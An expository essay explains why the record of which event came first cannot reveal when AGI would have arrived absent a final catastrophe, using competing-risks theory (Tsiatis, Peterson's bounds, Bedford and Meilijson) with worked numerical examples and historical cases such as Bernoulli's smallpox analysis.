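# Why observed history cannot show when AGI would have arrived had a catastrophe not come first

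## Arrival times, catastrophes and what the record can show

Competing risks are events that rule one another out, so an observer sees only the one that happens first. Causes of death are the standard example. Someone who dies of a heart attack at 60 cannot die of cancer at 70, and nobody learns whether they otherwise would have. Statisticians have studied such events since the eighteenth century, and their methods are used in medicine, insurance and engineering. The methods also bear on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, since a catastrophe might end the work on it first. AGI here means AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people can do.

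Suppose a war or a pandemic permanently ended civilization in 2040. AGI might have been five years away, fifty years away, or impossible to build, and the historical record would be the same in all three cases. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that no amount of data on which of two events came first, and when, can show whether the events depend on each other. The theorem is general, though the paper had causes of death in laboratory animals in mind. Unless we know whether the events depend on each other, we cannot tell from the data when the prevented event would have happened.

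### Two dates for every history

Each way the future might go has two dates, counted in years from today. The latent arrival time, A, is the date at which AGI would arrive if no final catastrophe came first. C is the date of the final catastrophe, an event such as extinction or permanent collapse after which nobody ever builds AGI. A war that only sets research back twenty years is not a final catastrophe, but it does make A later.

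The competition runs both ways. A catastrophe hides A, for obvious reasons. But once AGI exists, nothing that follows can be a final catastrophe in this sense, however terrible, because someone has already built AGI. A history in which people build AGI and it then wipes them out is an AGI-first history. So an observer gets one date, the earlier of the two, written T = min(A, C), and a label for which event it was. (The model assumes that the two never fall at the same instant.)

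A can also be infinite, if AGI would never arrive even without a catastrophe. That gives four kinds of history over any period of t years.

| History up to year t | The two dates | What an observer can record |
|---|---|---|
| AGI first | A ≤ t and A < C | "AGI", with its date A |
| Catastrophe first, AGI preempted | C ≤ t and C < A, with A finite | "Catastrophe", with its date C |
| Catastrophe first, AGI impossible | C ≤ t, with A infinite | "Catastrophe", with its date C |
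| Neither yet | A > t and C > t | No event in t years |

Most of the difficulty arises because the two catastrophe rows have the same entry in the last column. If a catastrophe ends the world in year 20, the record is "catastrophe, year 20" whether A was 21, 90 or infinity. The model assumes that A has a definite value even in a world that never reached it, which is disputable.

Medical statisticians have long needed infinite dates too, because some patients will never suffer the event under study. They call the resulting models "cure" models. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of 26 contributions to the method, separates several meanings of "cure". The relevant one here is immunity to one cause while the others stay possible, since a world that cannot produce AGI can still suffer a catastrophe.

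### Three quantities in the record and one outside it

A hypothetical archivist outside all these worlds records the date and kind of event for each of a vast number of them. The archivist can work out three things by counting these records.

The survival function is the probability that neither event has happened by year t:

S(t) = P(A > t and C > t)

The cause-specific rate is the chance per year of one event, given that neither has happened yet. For AGI, with h standing for a very short stretch of time:

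λ_A(t) = P(AGI comes first, between t and t + h, given A > t and C > t) / h, as h shrinks to zero

The catastrophe rate, λ_C(t), has the same form. Together the two rates determine the survival function, S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [λ_A(u) + λ_C(u)] du), since a world stays in the "neither" row only until AGI or catastrophe occurs.

The cumulative incidence is the probability that an event has happened by year t and happened first:

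F_A(t) = P(A ≤ t and A < C) = ∫₀ᵗ λ_A(u) S(u) du

The integral adds up, moment by moment, the worlds that have come through to time u with neither event and then get AGI.

Counting does not give the archivist the latent distribution, which is the probability distribution of A itself, whatever C may be:

G_A(t) = P(A ≤ t) = F_A(t) + P(C < A ≤ t)

The last term covers worlds where the catastrophe came first and AGI would otherwise have arrived by year t. The record contains no AGI arrival date for these worlds. Older writers call the latent distribution "net" and the cumulative incidence "crude". Birnbaum (1979), in *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks*, explains these terms as "potential" and "observable".

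A case with easy numbers helps here, and it is in no way a forecast. Among worlds where neither event has yet happened, let AGI arrive at 2% a year and a final catastrophe at 1% a year, and look at the worlds after 50 years. The two rates add up to 3%, so the share with neither event is exp(−0.03 × 50) = exp(−1.5), or 22.3%. The remaining 77.7% have had one event or the other. At every moment AGI is twice as likely as catastrophe to come next, so AGI takes two thirds of them. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, a survey of the theory for reliability engineers, gives the general formula for constant rates:

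F_A(t) = [λ_A / (λ_A + λ_C)] × (1 − exp(−(λ_A + λ_C) t))

With these numbers, AGI has come first in 51.8% of worlds and catastrophe in 25.9%. As time goes on, these shares approach two thirds and one third.

The 51.8% is the chance that AGI arrived within 50 years and before a catastrophe. The chance that it would have arrived by then without a catastrophe is G_A(50), which also includes some unknown part of the 25.9% chance that a catastrophe came first.

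The 2% rate is easy to misread in a similar way. It describes only worlds that are still running, and those may differ from the worlds that have dropped out. Lindqvist gives an example from maintenance. Crews take machine parts out of service before they break, and because they usually have some idea of each part's condition, they disproportionately remove the ones about to fail. The recorded failure rate is therefore lower than it would be if every part were left in service. The same could happen with AGI if, say, the same reckless race brought both AGI and catastrophe closer. Catastrophe would then remove many of the worlds that were nearest to AGI. The link could also run the other way, if the worlds that collapse are ones that were never going to build much of anything. Any such statistical link between A and C is called dependence.

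### What "identifiable" means

An estimate of a bent coin's bias is poor after ten tosses but good after ten thousand. More data improves the estimate because the bias is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of what one can observe determines it uniquely.

Suppose a café sells coffee and cake only as a set, for $9. The owner may think of the coffee as $4 and the cake as $5, or as $3 and $6. Every pair of prices that adds up to $9 predicts the same receipts, so no number of receipts can show which pair is right. The price of the set is identifiable from the receipts, but the price of the coffee is not. Finding it would take a different sort of information, such as a receipt for a coffee alone or the owner's word that the two prices are equal.

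Competing risks have the same structure. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (2026) describes the cause-specific rates and the cumulative incidences as the "basic identifiable quantities" that such data support. In the archivist example, the rates are 2% and 1%, and the cumulative incidences are 51.8% and 25.9%. The latent distribution is not among these quantities, so the data don't identify it, just as the café's data don't identify the price of the coffee.

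Many questions need only the identifiable part, which is when the first event happens and which event it is. An insurer who pays out on the first of two events doesn't need to know the date of the other. Similarly, someone asking "will AGI be here by 2076?" doesn't need to know when AGI would have arrived had a catastrophe not come first, because a world that has ended does not have AGI. That date does matter for the question "how long would AGI take if no catastrophe came first?", and questions of this kind have a long history.

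### From smallpox to two causes of failure

In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wanted to persuade France to inoculate its children against smallpox. Inoculation carried a small risk of death, so the size of the benefit mattered, and he asked how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox. Colleagues read his paper to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris that spring while he stayed in Basel (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002, *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*).

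Bernoulli faced the same problem as the archivist. If a child died of smallpox at four, no record could show when the child would otherwise have died. His memoir, printed in 1766, is available in English as Bernoulli and Blower's *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (2004), a reprint with a commentary by the biomathematician Sally Blower. It starts from 1,300 newborns and a table of deaths by age from Breslau. The table did not separate smallpox from other causes, so Bernoulli assumed that each year smallpox infected one in eight of those who had not yet had it and killed one in eight of those infected.

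Of the 1,300 newborns, 1,000 reached the age of one, and Bernoulli estimated that smallpox had killed about 17 in that first year. Without smallpox, 1,017 would have reached age one. In the second year, other diseases killed 133 of the 1,000. The same death rate among 1,017 children gives 135.3 deaths and leaves 881.7 alive at two, compared with 855 in the real table. Repeating the calculation up to age 25 gives 644 survivors instead of 565, and life expectancy at birth rises from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

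Bernoulli's estimate of the gain depends heavily on his assumption that the 17 rescued children were as likely as any others to die of something else the next year. He wrote that this was "undoubtedly" so. If smallpox mainly killed frail children, the rescued children would have died sooner than their neighbors, and the gain would have been smaller. Bernoulli had a reason to doubt that smallpox mainly killed the frail. Some epidemics killed a third of their victims and others one in forty, which suggested that the strength of the outbreak mattered more than the patient's constitution. That is a decent argument, but it relies on evidence from outside the table of deaths, which would look the same whether or not the frail were more likely to die of smallpox.

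The mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the paper before the Academy that November, and others still questioned Bernoulli's step after both men had died. *Multiple decrements or competing risks* (Seal, 1977) describes the same concern among actuaries for the German railway pension funds, who had to account for workers who might die or become too disabled to work. When one of them, Karup, published estimates of each risk as it would be without the other, some colleagues could not accept the idea of disability without mortality. Another objected that removing one cause would change the rest. Seal traces the name "competing risks" to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1950.

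By then most people who used the theory assumed that the causes were independent. In 1959 the British statistician David Cox pointed out that, with two causes of failure, this assumption hid an ambiguity, because different joint distributions of the two latent times can produce exactly the same records of first failures and their causes. Lindqvist credits Cox with the two-cause case and Tsiatis with the general one.

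### One unfinished history

As of December 2026, nobody has built AGI in the sense used here, and no final catastrophe has occurred. Forecasters therefore have one unfinished history. It belongs in the bottom row of the table and shows only that A and C both lie in the future.

The record so far shows only that neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened, which is very little to go on. In the standard method for fitting rates to data, which Lindqvist sets out, a case that is still running enters the calculation only through the survival function, the probability that neither event has happened yet. It counts against a high combined rate but gives no information about how that rate divides between AGI and catastrophe. Suppose both rates had been constant for the past ten years. With AGI at 2% a year and catastrophe at 1%, the chance of seeing neither event in that time is exp(−0.3), about 74%.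 The chance is the same if the two rates are swapped, or if AGI has the whole 3% and catastrophe cannot happen. The 2% and 1% in the running example are assumptions, and a forecaster who wanted to replace them would need evidence beyond the fact that neither event has happened, such as trends in AI research or the history of past disasters.

Tsiatis's theorem assumes far more data than a forecaster has, since a forecaster has only one unfinished world and no record of finished ones. Tsiatis assumes that the observable functions are "known precisely", and Birnbaum, posing the same problem for the US National Center for Health Statistics, supposes "practically unlimited numbers of observations". For AGI, that means the archivist's complete file, which covers as many finished worlds as anyone could want, each with its date and cause of ending, and has no errors in the counts. The archivist would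 know the 51.8% and the 25.9% exactly. Even then, by the theorem, the file could not show whether A and C depend on each other.

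## Tsiatis's theorem: why the record cannot reveal dependence

Tsiatis's paper is three pages long and formed part of a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley. Theorem 1 shows that everything in the archivist's file can be worked out from exactly how the latent dates A and C vary together. Theorem 2 shows that the file does not uniquely determine how the dates vary together. Whatever the file contains, a model with independent dates would produce the same file.

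### From the latent dates to the record

Both theorems use the joint survival function, which has a separate place for each date:

H(s, t) = P(A > s and C > t)

So H(10, 30) is the probability that AGI would come after year 10 and the catastrophe after year 30. Setting both arguments to t gives the survival function, S(t) = H(t, t). Setting the second argument to zero removes the condition on the catastrophe, because any final catastrophe lies after today. This gives the latent survival function, H(t, 0) = P(A > t) = 1 − G_A(t), where G_A(t) is the latent distribution.

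By Theorem 1, the cause-specific rates are slopes of H at points where the two dates are equal. In the form that Lindqvist gives,

λ_A(t) = −∂ log H(s, t)/∂s, evaluated at s = t

The catastrophe rate λ_C(t) uses the slope in the t direction instead.

The proof starts with the chance that AGI arrives between t and t + h and comes first. This is hard to compute directly because both dates vary, so the proof bounds it from above and below. If AGI arrives in that interval and comes first, then C is later than t, so the chance is at most P(t < A ≤ t + h and C > t) = H(t, t) − H(t + h, t). If AGI arrives in that interval and C is later than t + h, then AGI has come first, so the chance is at least H(t, t + h) − H(t + h, t + h). If H is smooth, both bounds divided by h approach minus the slope of H in the s direction at (t, t) as h shrinks to zero. Dividing by S(t) then gives the rate. Birnbaum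 credits this identity to Tsiatis and notes that Berman had published an equivalent one for independent dates in 1963.

H is like the height of a landscape in which the AGI date increases to the east and the catastrophe date increases to the north. The record gives the height and the two slopes at every point on the diagonal, where the dates are equal. The latent distribution of the AGI date depends on the height along the southern edge, H(t, 0), which the diagonal touches only at its starting point. Many landscapes have the same heights and slopes along the diagonal but different heights along that edge, so even a perfect record would not determine the latent distribution.

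### A matching model with independent dates

Theorem 2 picks out one of these landscapes. Take the rates in the file, λ_A(t) and λ_C(t), whatever they are, and define two new dates, A\* and C\*, independent of each other, with

P(A\* > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ_A(u) du) and P(C\* > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ_C(u) du)

The archivist measures how fast AGI arrives among worlds that are still running, and assumes it would have arrived at the same rate in the worlds that a catastrophe ended. Bernoulli likewise assumed that the children he imagined saved from smallpox would die at the same rate as the children who were still alive.

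The new model has to reproduce the file. Since A\* and C\* are independent, the chance that both lie beyond t is the product of the two expressions above, exp(−∫₀ᵗ [λ_A(u) + λ_C(u)] du). This is S(t), so the model gives the right share of worlds with neither event at every date. Worlds still running at t have C\* > t, but under independence this has no bearing on A\*. The chance per year of AGI in those worlds is therefore A\*'s own rate, λ_A(t), as in the file. The cumulative incidence of AGI is the integral of λ_A(u) S(u), so it matches too, and the same argument covers catastrophe.

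In the running example, the rates are constant at 2% a year for AGI and 1% for catastrophe. Under the independent model, P(A\* > 50) = exp(−1), or 36.8%, so AGI would have arrived within 50 years in 63.2% of worlds if no catastrophe had come first. AGI came first within that time in 51.8% of worlds. The other 11.4 points are worlds where a catastrophe came first but AGI would otherwise have arrived by year 50. They make up 44% of the worlds where catastrophe came first by year 50.

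A different model with the same record is easy to build, because the file leaves blank what would have happened after each catastrophe. Suppose worlds run exactly as before, at 2% and 1%, until the first event. But suppose catastrophes tend to strike when AGI is close, so that in a world that suffered one, AGI would otherwise have arrived at 4% a year from then on. A world lacks AGI at year 50 either because neither event has happened, or because a catastrophe hit it in some year u and AGI would still not have come by year 50:

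P(A > 50) = exp(−1.5) + ∫₀⁵⁰ 0.01 exp(−0.03u) exp(−0.04(50 − u)) du = 0.311

| After 50 years | Independent dates | AGI nearer in worlds hit by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| AGI came first | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Catastrophe came first | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| AGI would have arrived without a catastrophe | 63.2% | 68.9% |

The top three rows agree at every other date as well, since the two models differ only in what they put in the blanks.

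### When the independent model exists, and when it is unique

Tsiatis assumed that H was smooth. *Transformation Yielding Reliability Models Based on Independent Random Variables* (Langberg, Quinzi and Proschan, 1977), a survey for reliability engineers, covers the case without that assumption. A theorem by Douglas Miller gives a matching independent model if the two events never tie and there is no instant at which each has a positive probability of occurring. Langberg and colleagues showed that the condition on instants is also necessary.

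In the one exception, the file can refute independence. Suppose that in 5% of worlds a machine switched on at midnight on a fixed date turns out to be AGI, and that in another 5% switching it on at the same midnight sets off a final catastrophe. If the two dates were independent, each would have some chance of falling on that midnight, so in a few worlds both would. The file contains no such ties, so the dates cannot be independent. This doesn't happen when the probability of each event is spread over time, as it is in the running example and in most forecasts.

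The independent model is also unique, but only for dates that some worlds reach with neither event. In *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, Bedford and Meilijson (1997) state the usual requirement that the two dates share the same upper limit and that neither has any probability piled on a single instant. If, by year 100, a catastrophe had ended every world that had not reached AGI, no world would remain in which to observe a later arrival, so even someone sure of independence could not say how likely AGI would have been in year 150.

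The independent model can also put some probability on AGI never arriving. Lindqvist calls this an "atom at infinity", and Miller's theorem requires only that at least one of the dates be finite for certain. The probability of "never" is exp(−∫₀^∞ λ_A(u) du), which is zero if the rate stays at 2% forever. Suppose instead that the file showed AGI arriving at 2% a year for 50 years and not at all after that, while catastrophes continued at 1% a year. The integral would equal 1, and the independent model would make AGI impossible in 36.8% of worlds. The same file also fits a model in which AGI is always possible and would have arrived exactly one year after each catastrophe. So the 36.8% comes partly from the assumption of independence, and the record alone does not establish it.

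### Tsiatis's example

To show how far the independent model can stray from the truth, Tsiatis took two causes of death with the joint survival function

H(s, t) = exp(−0.1s − 0.2t − δst)

Ages are in arbitrary units, and Tsiatis chose the formula for its simplicity, with no particular diseases in mind. The number δ sets the strength of the dependence, and δ = 0 means independence. Setting t = 0 removes the last two terms, so the true latent survival for the first cause is exp(−0.1s) whatever δ is. An animal exposed only to that cause would face a constant death rate of 0.1.

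However, Theorem 1 gives the rate in the record as 0.1 + δt. Assuming independence, we would treat this as the first cause's own rate and integrate it to get a latent survival of exp(−0.1t − δt²/2). For δ = 0.02 and age 10, this is exp(−2), or 0.14, when the true figure is exp(−1), or 0.37. The same calculation for the second cause gives 0.05 instead of 0.14. The independent model still gives the correct overall survival function, which an experimenter can check. At age 10, the true model gives H(10, 10) = exp(−5), and the independent model gives exp(−2) × exp(−3) = exp(−5).

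The error comes from the selection of survivors. When δ is positive, an animal that would survive one cause for a long time tends to die early from the other. The animals still alive at age 10 have all escaped the second cause so far, so as a group they are more vulnerable to the first. Their recorded death rate from the first cause has risen to 0.3, but it would have stayed at 0.1 in a population exposed to that cause alone.

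The formula gives a probability distribution only if δ is at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so this example is exactly at the limit. The paper also plots curves for a second value, printed as δ = 0.1, which seems to break the condition. With δ = 0.1, the chance that both latent times fall within the first unit of age, 1 − H(1, 0) − H(0, 1) + H(1, 1), comes to about −0.05. A probability cannot be negative, so the curves for δ = 0.1 compare the independence calculation with a distribution that cannot exist. The theorem is unaffected because its proof does not use the example, and δ = 0.02 is still a valid illustration.

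The error can also go the other way. Langberg and colleagues work through a pair of components with H(s, t) = 1/(1 + s + t), which arises if each machine has a hidden quality that speeds up or slows down both kinds of failure together. The matching independent model gives each component a survival probability of 1/√(1 + 2t), which is one third at t = 4. The true latent probability is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth. The machines still running are disproportionately the good ones, so their failure rate makes both components look sturdier than they are.

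Hidden differences of this kind are common in medicine. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, imagined five equally common groups of patients with death rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Within each group, dying and leaving the study are independent. If the rates of leaving are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so that the patients most likely to die are also the most likely to leave, the calculation that assumes independence gives 31% survival when true survival is 20%. If the rates of leaving are in the opposite order, it gives 9%. Slud and Rubinstein add that the error was noticeable only when the link was strong and many patients left, about two thirds of them in these two cases. This may reassure a medical statistician who has reason to think the link is weak, but its strength cannot be measured from the record of first events.

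### Why a good fit is no evidence

Researchers often assumed that the risks were independent, calculated the cumulative incidences, compared them with their data, and ended "with expressions of satisfaction" at how well the two agreed. Tsiatis replied that this agreement "cannot be considered as any kind of confirmation" of independence. The agreement was guaranteed, because some model with independent risks fits nearly every record, including records that strongly dependent risks produced. Similarly, someone could assume that the café's coffee and cake cost $4.50 each and take the $9 total on the receipts as proof of those prices.

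Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, distinguishes identifying assumptions from refutable ones. An assumption identifies a quantity if, once we make it, the data fix that quantity uniquely. An assumption is refutable if some possible data would contradict it. Independence identifies the latent distribution, but no data can refute it except in the odd case where both events happen at the same instant. Slud and Rubinstein write that the observations "can in no way contradict" independence, and they give this as one of the two main reasons it had become the standard assumption. The other is that the bounds available without any assumption are usually too wide to be useful. These reasons explain why independence is commonly assumed, but they are hardly reasons to believe it.

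More data do not help either. Suppose the archivist examines ten thousand worlds after 50 years. Under both models in the table, we should expect AGI to have come first in about 5,179 of them, a catastrophe to have come first in 2,590, and neither to have happened in 2,231. Both models also give the same probability to every possible record, down to the dates of individual events. A forecaster who starts out thinking independence twice as likely as the other model should still think so after reading a million records. Forecasters who start with different odds on the two models will not move closer together, as they normally would with enough evidence, because none of these records favors either model.

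In one example, Slud and Rubinstein took 167 men with advanced prostate cancer, of whom 113 had died of heart attacks and 54 of strokes or blood clots in the lungs, and estimated how long the men would have survived if heart attacks had been the only danger. One calculation assumed that the two kinds of death were independent across the whole group. Another assumed independence only among men who were alike in age, blood pressure and several other measures. The two estimates never differed by more than 0.006, but their agreement did not show that the deaths were independent. Slud and Rubinstein had chosen these data because they thought it plausible that the two kinds of death were dependent even among men alike on all those measures, and neither calculation could have detected such dependence.

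Learning the two latent distributions from some other source would show when AGI would have come, but it would still not reveal the dependence. Suppose AGI came first in two worlds, in years 10 and 20, and catastrophes would otherwise have struck in years 60 and 70 respectively. Swapping the two catastrophe dates leaves the record unchanged, since AGI still came first in years 10 and 20. It also leaves both lists of dates unchanged, but the world with the earlier AGI now has the later catastrophe. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2013) makes the same kind of exchange on a continuous distribution, shifting small amounts of probability between squares off the diagonal in a checkerboard pattern that leaves all the totals unchanged. The general result is due to the statistician Martin Crowder, who in 1991 called the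 situation an "identifiability crisis".

Tsiatis concluded that a realistic treatment of competing risks would require studying the biology more closely than latent times allow. The paper quotes an example from the statistician Chin Long Chiang, who asked whether people with arteriosclerotic heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia than people without a heart condition. To find out, a doctor would have to examine patients while they were alive, because a list of dates and causes of death would not be enough. The theorem covers only lists of that kind, and further information about each world might narrow the answer.

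### What the record still fixes

Despite the theorem, the cause-specific rates and cumulative incidences can still be identified, since they are the same in every compatible model. They are enough to predict what will happen in a world exposed to both risks, whether or not A and C are linked.

The link between the dates of AGI and catastrophe starts to matter when someone asks what would happen if the risks changed. Suppose a government could remove the danger of a final catastrophe and wanted to know how much this would raise the chance of AGI within 50 years. If the dates are independent, the chance rises by 11.4 points, from 51.8% to 63.2%. If AGI was nearer in the worlds that catastrophes ended, and would have arrived there at a rate of 4% a year, the chance rises by 17.1 points. Similarly, in Lindqvist's example of maintenance crews, engineers who assume that breakdowns and preventive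 repairs are independent must accept that machines would break down at the same rate if the repairs stopped, which Lindqvist calls "completely unreasonable". We know the assumption is wrong only because we know what the crews do, since the records of breakdowns and repairs would look the same if it were right.

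## How wide the range of compatible arrival dates is

The two models compared above fit the same record, but they put the chance that AGI would have arrived within 50 years at 63.2% and 68.9%. Other models of dependence would give other figures, though the record rules some out. Arthur Peterson worked out which ones in 1976. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper about decisions in such cases, credits him with beginning the study of "partial identification" in competing risks. A quantity is partially identified if unlimited data would confine it to a range but not to a single value.

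### Peterson's bounds

The bounds follow from the identity that defined the latent distribution:

G_A(t) = F_A(t) + P(C < A ≤ t)

The archivist knows F_A(t) but not the last term, which covers the worlds where a catastrophe hid AGI's arrival. That term can't be less than zero. It also can't be more than F_C(t), the share of worlds where a catastrophe came first by year t, because every world it counts is one of those. So

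F_A(t) ≤ G_A(t) ≤ F_A(t) + F_C(t)

The right-hand side is the probability that either event has happened by year t. The width of the range is F_C(t), the probability that a catastrophe came first.

In the running example, the chance that AGI would have arrived within 50 years without a catastrophe is therefore somewhere between 51.8% and 77.7%.

The bottom of the range is correct if none of the worlds that catastrophes ended would have had AGI by year 50, for example because only societies incapable of building AGI ever collapsed. The top is correct if all of those worlds would have had it by then. This could happen if every final catastrophe were a war that started because somebody was going to switch on a working AGI the next day. Both scenarios involve extreme dependence between catastrophe and the arrival of AGI, and observed history is compatible with both.

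| Year | Lowest possible chance that AGI would have arrived | Highest possible chance | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.3% | 25.9% | 8.6 |
| 25 | 35.2% | 52.8% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 51.8% | 77.7% | 25.9 |
| 100 | 63.3% | 95.0% | 31.7 |
| 200 | 66.5% | 99.8% | 33.3 |

Under the same bounds, the highest possible curve reaches 50% in year 23 and the lowest in year 46, so the median latent arrival time is between 23 and 46 years. The date by which AGI would have been 75% likely is much less certain. It could be as early as year 46, or the probability might never reach 75%, because the lowest curve levels off at two thirds.

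### Why some curves inside the bounds are impossible

Peterson's bounds apply to one date at a time. For any date and any figure between the bounds for that date, some model fits the record and gives that figure. But Crowder found that many rising curves drawn between the bounds are not possible.

*The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1995) gives a small set of data on ten machine parts. Five failed, at times 2, 4.5, 5, 7.5 and 7.8. The other five were taken out of use for other reasons before they could fail, at times 1, 1.5, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.1. By time 5, three parts had failed and four had been removed, so between three and seven of the ten would have failed by then if all had stayed in use. By time 7.8 the range is five to ten. If seven would have failed by time 5, at least nine would have failed by time 7.8, because two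 more parts failed at 7.5 and 7.8. Seven by time 5 and eight by time 7.8 therefore cannot both be right, even though each number is within its range.

The gap between the latent distribution and the cumulative incidence is P(C < A ≤ t), which we cannot observe. A world where a catastrophe struck in year 12 and AGI would have arrived in year 20 counts toward the gap from year 20 onward. Because worlds never leave the gap once they enter it, the gap never shrinks as t increases.

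Suppose a forecaster with the archivist's file says that AGI would have arrived by year 25 in 50% of worlds and by year 50 in 60%. Each figure is within the bounds in the table, but the two are incompatible. AGI actually came first between years 25 and 50 in 16.6% of worlds, so a forecaster who starts from 50% has to reach at least 66.6% by year 50. The gap between the forecast and the share of worlds where AGI actually came first cannot shrink, but a forecast of 60% would reduce it from 14.8 points to 8.2.

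A curve also cannot run along the upper bound for several years. That would mean that whenever a catastrophe struck in those years, AGI would otherwise have arrived at the same instant, and the model rules out ties. A curve can touch the upper bound at a single date, or stay just below it for as long as we like, as it would if AGI were always one day away when the catastrophe struck.

In their 1997 paper, Bedford and Meilijson proved that any curve that stays below the upper bound, and whose gap never shrinks, belongs to some model that fits the record. Their proof builds the model by assigning a hidden AGI date to each world that a catastrophe ended. The gap gives how many of these hidden dates fall before each year. The world with the earliest catastrophe gets the earliest hidden date, the world with the next catastrophe gets the next date, and so on. Since the gap at any date is smaller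 than the share of worlds already lost, every hidden AGI date falls after the catastrophe in its own world, as it should.

The same construction fills in the hidden catastrophe dates in worlds where AGI came first. The two sets of hidden dates can be filled in independently, so any possible curve for AGI can go with any possible curve for catastrophe. Even if we learned exactly when catastrophes would have come without AGI, the range for AGI would be just as wide.

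### If AGI would arrive at a constant rate

Many of the curves that pass these tests have odd shapes, and a forecaster may have reason to rule them out. Suppose that, without catastrophes, AGI would arrive at some constant rate λ, so that G_A(t) = 1 − exp(−λt). Bedford and Meilijson worked out which values of λ fit a record like the one in the running example, where the observed rates are also constant.

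The upper bound is 1 − exp(−0.03t), so λ cannot be more than 3% a year. It cannot be exactly 3% either, since the curve would then run along the upper bound at every date. For the other end, Lindqvist uses the fact that the gap never shrinks, which means that the latent curve must always rise at least as fast as the cumulative incidence:

λ exp(−λt) ≥ 0.02 exp(−0.03t) for every t

At t = 0 this requires λ to be at least 2%. Every rate from 2% up to, but not including, 3% fits the record. The median wait for AGI is (ln 2)/λ, so it is between 23 and 35 years. The chance that AGI would have arrived by year 50 is at least 63.2% and just under 77.7%. Assuming a constant rate raises the bottom of Peterson's range and leaves the top unchanged.

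Assuming independence gives the slowest of these rates, 2%. No worlds have dropped out at the very start, so the latent rate cannot begin below the recorded 2%, and because it is constant it stays at or above 2%. Bedford and Meilijson prove a more general version for other families of curves, in which an independent model again gives the longest life compatible with the record. They worried that engineers tend to mention the independence assumption briefly and then treat the result as a typical estimate of how long a part will last, when it may be the most optimistic one. Someone who uses the independent model to judge how long we would have to prepare for AGI could make the same mistake.

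Still, the faster rates require catastrophes to be much more common in worlds where AGI is near. If λ is 2.5%, about half of the worlds that a catastrophe ended in the first year would otherwise have reached AGI by the end of that year, even though AGI arrives in only about 2% of all worlds in that year. That could happen if rivals went to war over a nearly finished AGI, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that reckless societies tend to progress faster.

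An assumption about shape can sometimes narrow the range to a single value. In another of Bedford and Meilijson's examples, machines fail at a constant rate of one a year, so their average life is one year, and inspectors scrap in advance every machine that would have failed in its first year. The record then has 63% of the machines leaving at time zero and the rest failing after year one. A statistician who knew only this record and that the underlying rate is constant could use Peterson's bounds to put the rate between about 0.14 and 1. The rule that the gap cannot shrink leaves only 1, which is the true rate. But if the inspectors had caught every machine that would fail within some period longer than the average life, a range would have remained. In the running example, the assumption still leaves a range of twelve years for the median.

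### Limits on how different the lost worlds were

We could also make an assumption about the worlds that catastrophes ended, rather than about the shape of the curve. Slud and Rubinstein define a ratio, ρ(t), that lets us do this. Applied to AGI, ρ(t) is the chance per year, at time t, that AGI would arrive in worlds that a catastrophe has already ended, divided by the chance per year in worlds that are still running. If ρ is always 1, we get the same curve as under independence. If ρ is always 0, AGI would never have arrived in the lost worlds, which gives Peterson's lower bound. As ρ goes to infinity, we approach the upper bound.

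Once we choose ρ, the record determines the latent distribution, and a higher ρ always makes AGI earlier. So if we assume only that ρ is between two limits at every date, the curves for those limits become the new bounds. The model in which AGI would have arrived at 4% a year in lost worlds and 2% in running ones has a ρ of 2. The same integral, with different rates after the catastrophe, gives the rest of this table for the running example.

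| Assumed limits on ρ | Chance that AGI would have arrived within 50 years |
|---|---|
| No limits | 51.8% to 77.7% |
| Between 1/5 and 5 | 54.8% to 74.6% |
| Between 1/2 and 2 | 58.5% to 68.9% |
| Exactly 1 | 63.2% |

Limiting ρ to between 1/2 and 2 cuts the width of the range from 25.9 percentage points to 10.4. The same limit has a similar effect in Slud and Rubinstein's prostate-cancer data. Peterson's bounds there put the share of men who would have been alive after 51 months, if only heart attacks could have killed them, between 17% and 43%. The limit on ρ narrows that to between 26% and 36%.

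The limits have to come from outside the record. Slud and Rubinstein suggest treating a patient's removal from a study as a shock that multiplies the later death rate, and asking how large the multiplier could plausibly be. They also suggest comparing the known risk factors of patients who left with those of patients who stayed. A doctor can often make this comparison, but nobody can inspect worlds that a catastrophe has ended. A forecaster would have to argue from causes, for example by asking how much closer to AGI a world on the brink of nuclear war is likely to be than a peaceful world in the same year.

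If the latent rate is assumed to be constant, any finite ceiling on ρ, even 1,000, rules out every rate except 2%. A constant rate above 2% would require ρ to be infinite at the start, because AGI would have to be imminent in some of the first worlds lost. Forecasters should be suspicious of such a precise result, since it depends mostly on the rate being exactly constant, which there is little reason to believe.

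### Comparing two records: the war on cancer

The best-known attempt to get useful answers from such bounds concerns the "war on cancer" that President Nixon declared in 1971. Thirty years later, the age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States was essentially unchanged, and many people had declared the war a failure. Over the same period, deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen sharply. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, asked whether this fall was hiding progress against cancer. People who would once have died of heart attacks were living long enough to die of cancer, and they may have been especially prone to it, since smoking and obesity contribute to both diseases.

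Honoré and Lleras-Muney combined death certificates with census counts for 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. They followed people from age 45 to age 80 and analysed white men, white women, black men and black women separately. Although there were about 40 million observations for white men alone in each year, Peterson's bounds on survival from cancer were too wide to show whether it had improved or worsened. More data would not have narrowed the bounds, because their width came from the number of people who had died of something else.

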